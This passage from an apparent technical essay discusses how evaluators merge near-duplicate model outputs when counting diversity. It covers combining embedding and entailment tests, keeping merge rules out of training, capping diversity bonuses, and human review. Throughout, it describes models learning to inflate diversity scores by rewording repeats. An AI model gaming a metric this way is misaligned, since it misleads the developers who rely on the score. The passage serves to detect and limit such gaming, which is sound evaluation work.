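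Some reductions are less likely to cause false merges. Translating all items into one language lets duplicates written in different languages merge, and it causes false merges only where the translation loses a distinction. Deleting code that never runs should cause almost no false merges.

If several tests must agree that two items are distinct, a match on any one test merges the pair, so a rewording escapes merging only if every test misses it. If three tests each miss 10% of rewordings independently, only 0.1% escape. But false matches also add up, so three tests that each wrongly match 1% of distinct pairs would together match about 3%. On a list of 200 distinct items, discarding any item that matches an earlier one would then leave about 34, compared with 87 for a single test.

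The evaluator can make each test stricter to compensate. In the earlier example with two bell curves, a single test with a 1% false-merge rate misses 25% of equivalent pairs. Three independent tests that split the same 1% would each miss 39%, but only 6% of equivalent pairs would be missed by all three.

Combining the tests is a real improvement if they fail on different rewordings, and the evidence on embeddings and entailment suggests that they often do. Arakelyan and colleagues' rewordings changed entailment labels but stayed close in embedding space, while the rewordings in the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task had low similarity scores but passed an entailment test. But a new reason can make all the tests fail at once, so combining them helps least in that case.

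Combining tests also combines their false merges. If an embedding test matches a claim with its negation, the two are merged regardless of the other tests' results. Letting a contradiction label from an NLI model block the merge would fix this, but a rewording that the model mislabels as a contradiction would then stay unmerged.

**Keeping a merge rule out of training.** If a model's count of distinct items rises by 50% under the merge rule it was trained on but barely rises under another rule, most of the gain is probably inflation. The second rule needs its own labels and preferably a different kind of test. Neither DARLING's main result nor the embedding scores in *Forty Shades of Blue* provide this. A withheld rule makes the same false merges it would make otherwise, but developers who can't see the rule can't point them out.

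A withheld rule also becomes less effective with repeated use. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of a model and releases the one with the highest count. If the counts vary by chance with a standard deviation of one item, the released version will appear, on average, about 1.9 items better than it is. Repeated selection can also favour versions whose wording happens to suit the withheld rule.

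**Limiting the reward for rewording.** *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) caps the diversity bonus and gives it only to correct solutions. This stops a model from giving up correct answers for variety, and it adds no false merges because the method doesn't merge responses. But a correct solution that is merely reworded can still receive the bonus, up to the cap. Length penalties reduce the reward for long explanations, but they also penalise responses that need the space.

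An evaluator can find repeats that escaped merging by showing reviewers each sampled item beside items from other groups that have the same core answer or the closest embeddings. Comparing the results before and after training separates accidental misses from those the model learned to produce. If reviewers find repeats among 5 of 100 sampled groups before training and 25 of 100 afterwards, the increase is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 30.

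Reviewers make false merges too. If they wrongly mark 3% of items as repeats, a list of 200 distinct items loses six. That is far fewer than the automatic tests lose in the example above, but reviewers can find only the repeats they are shown.
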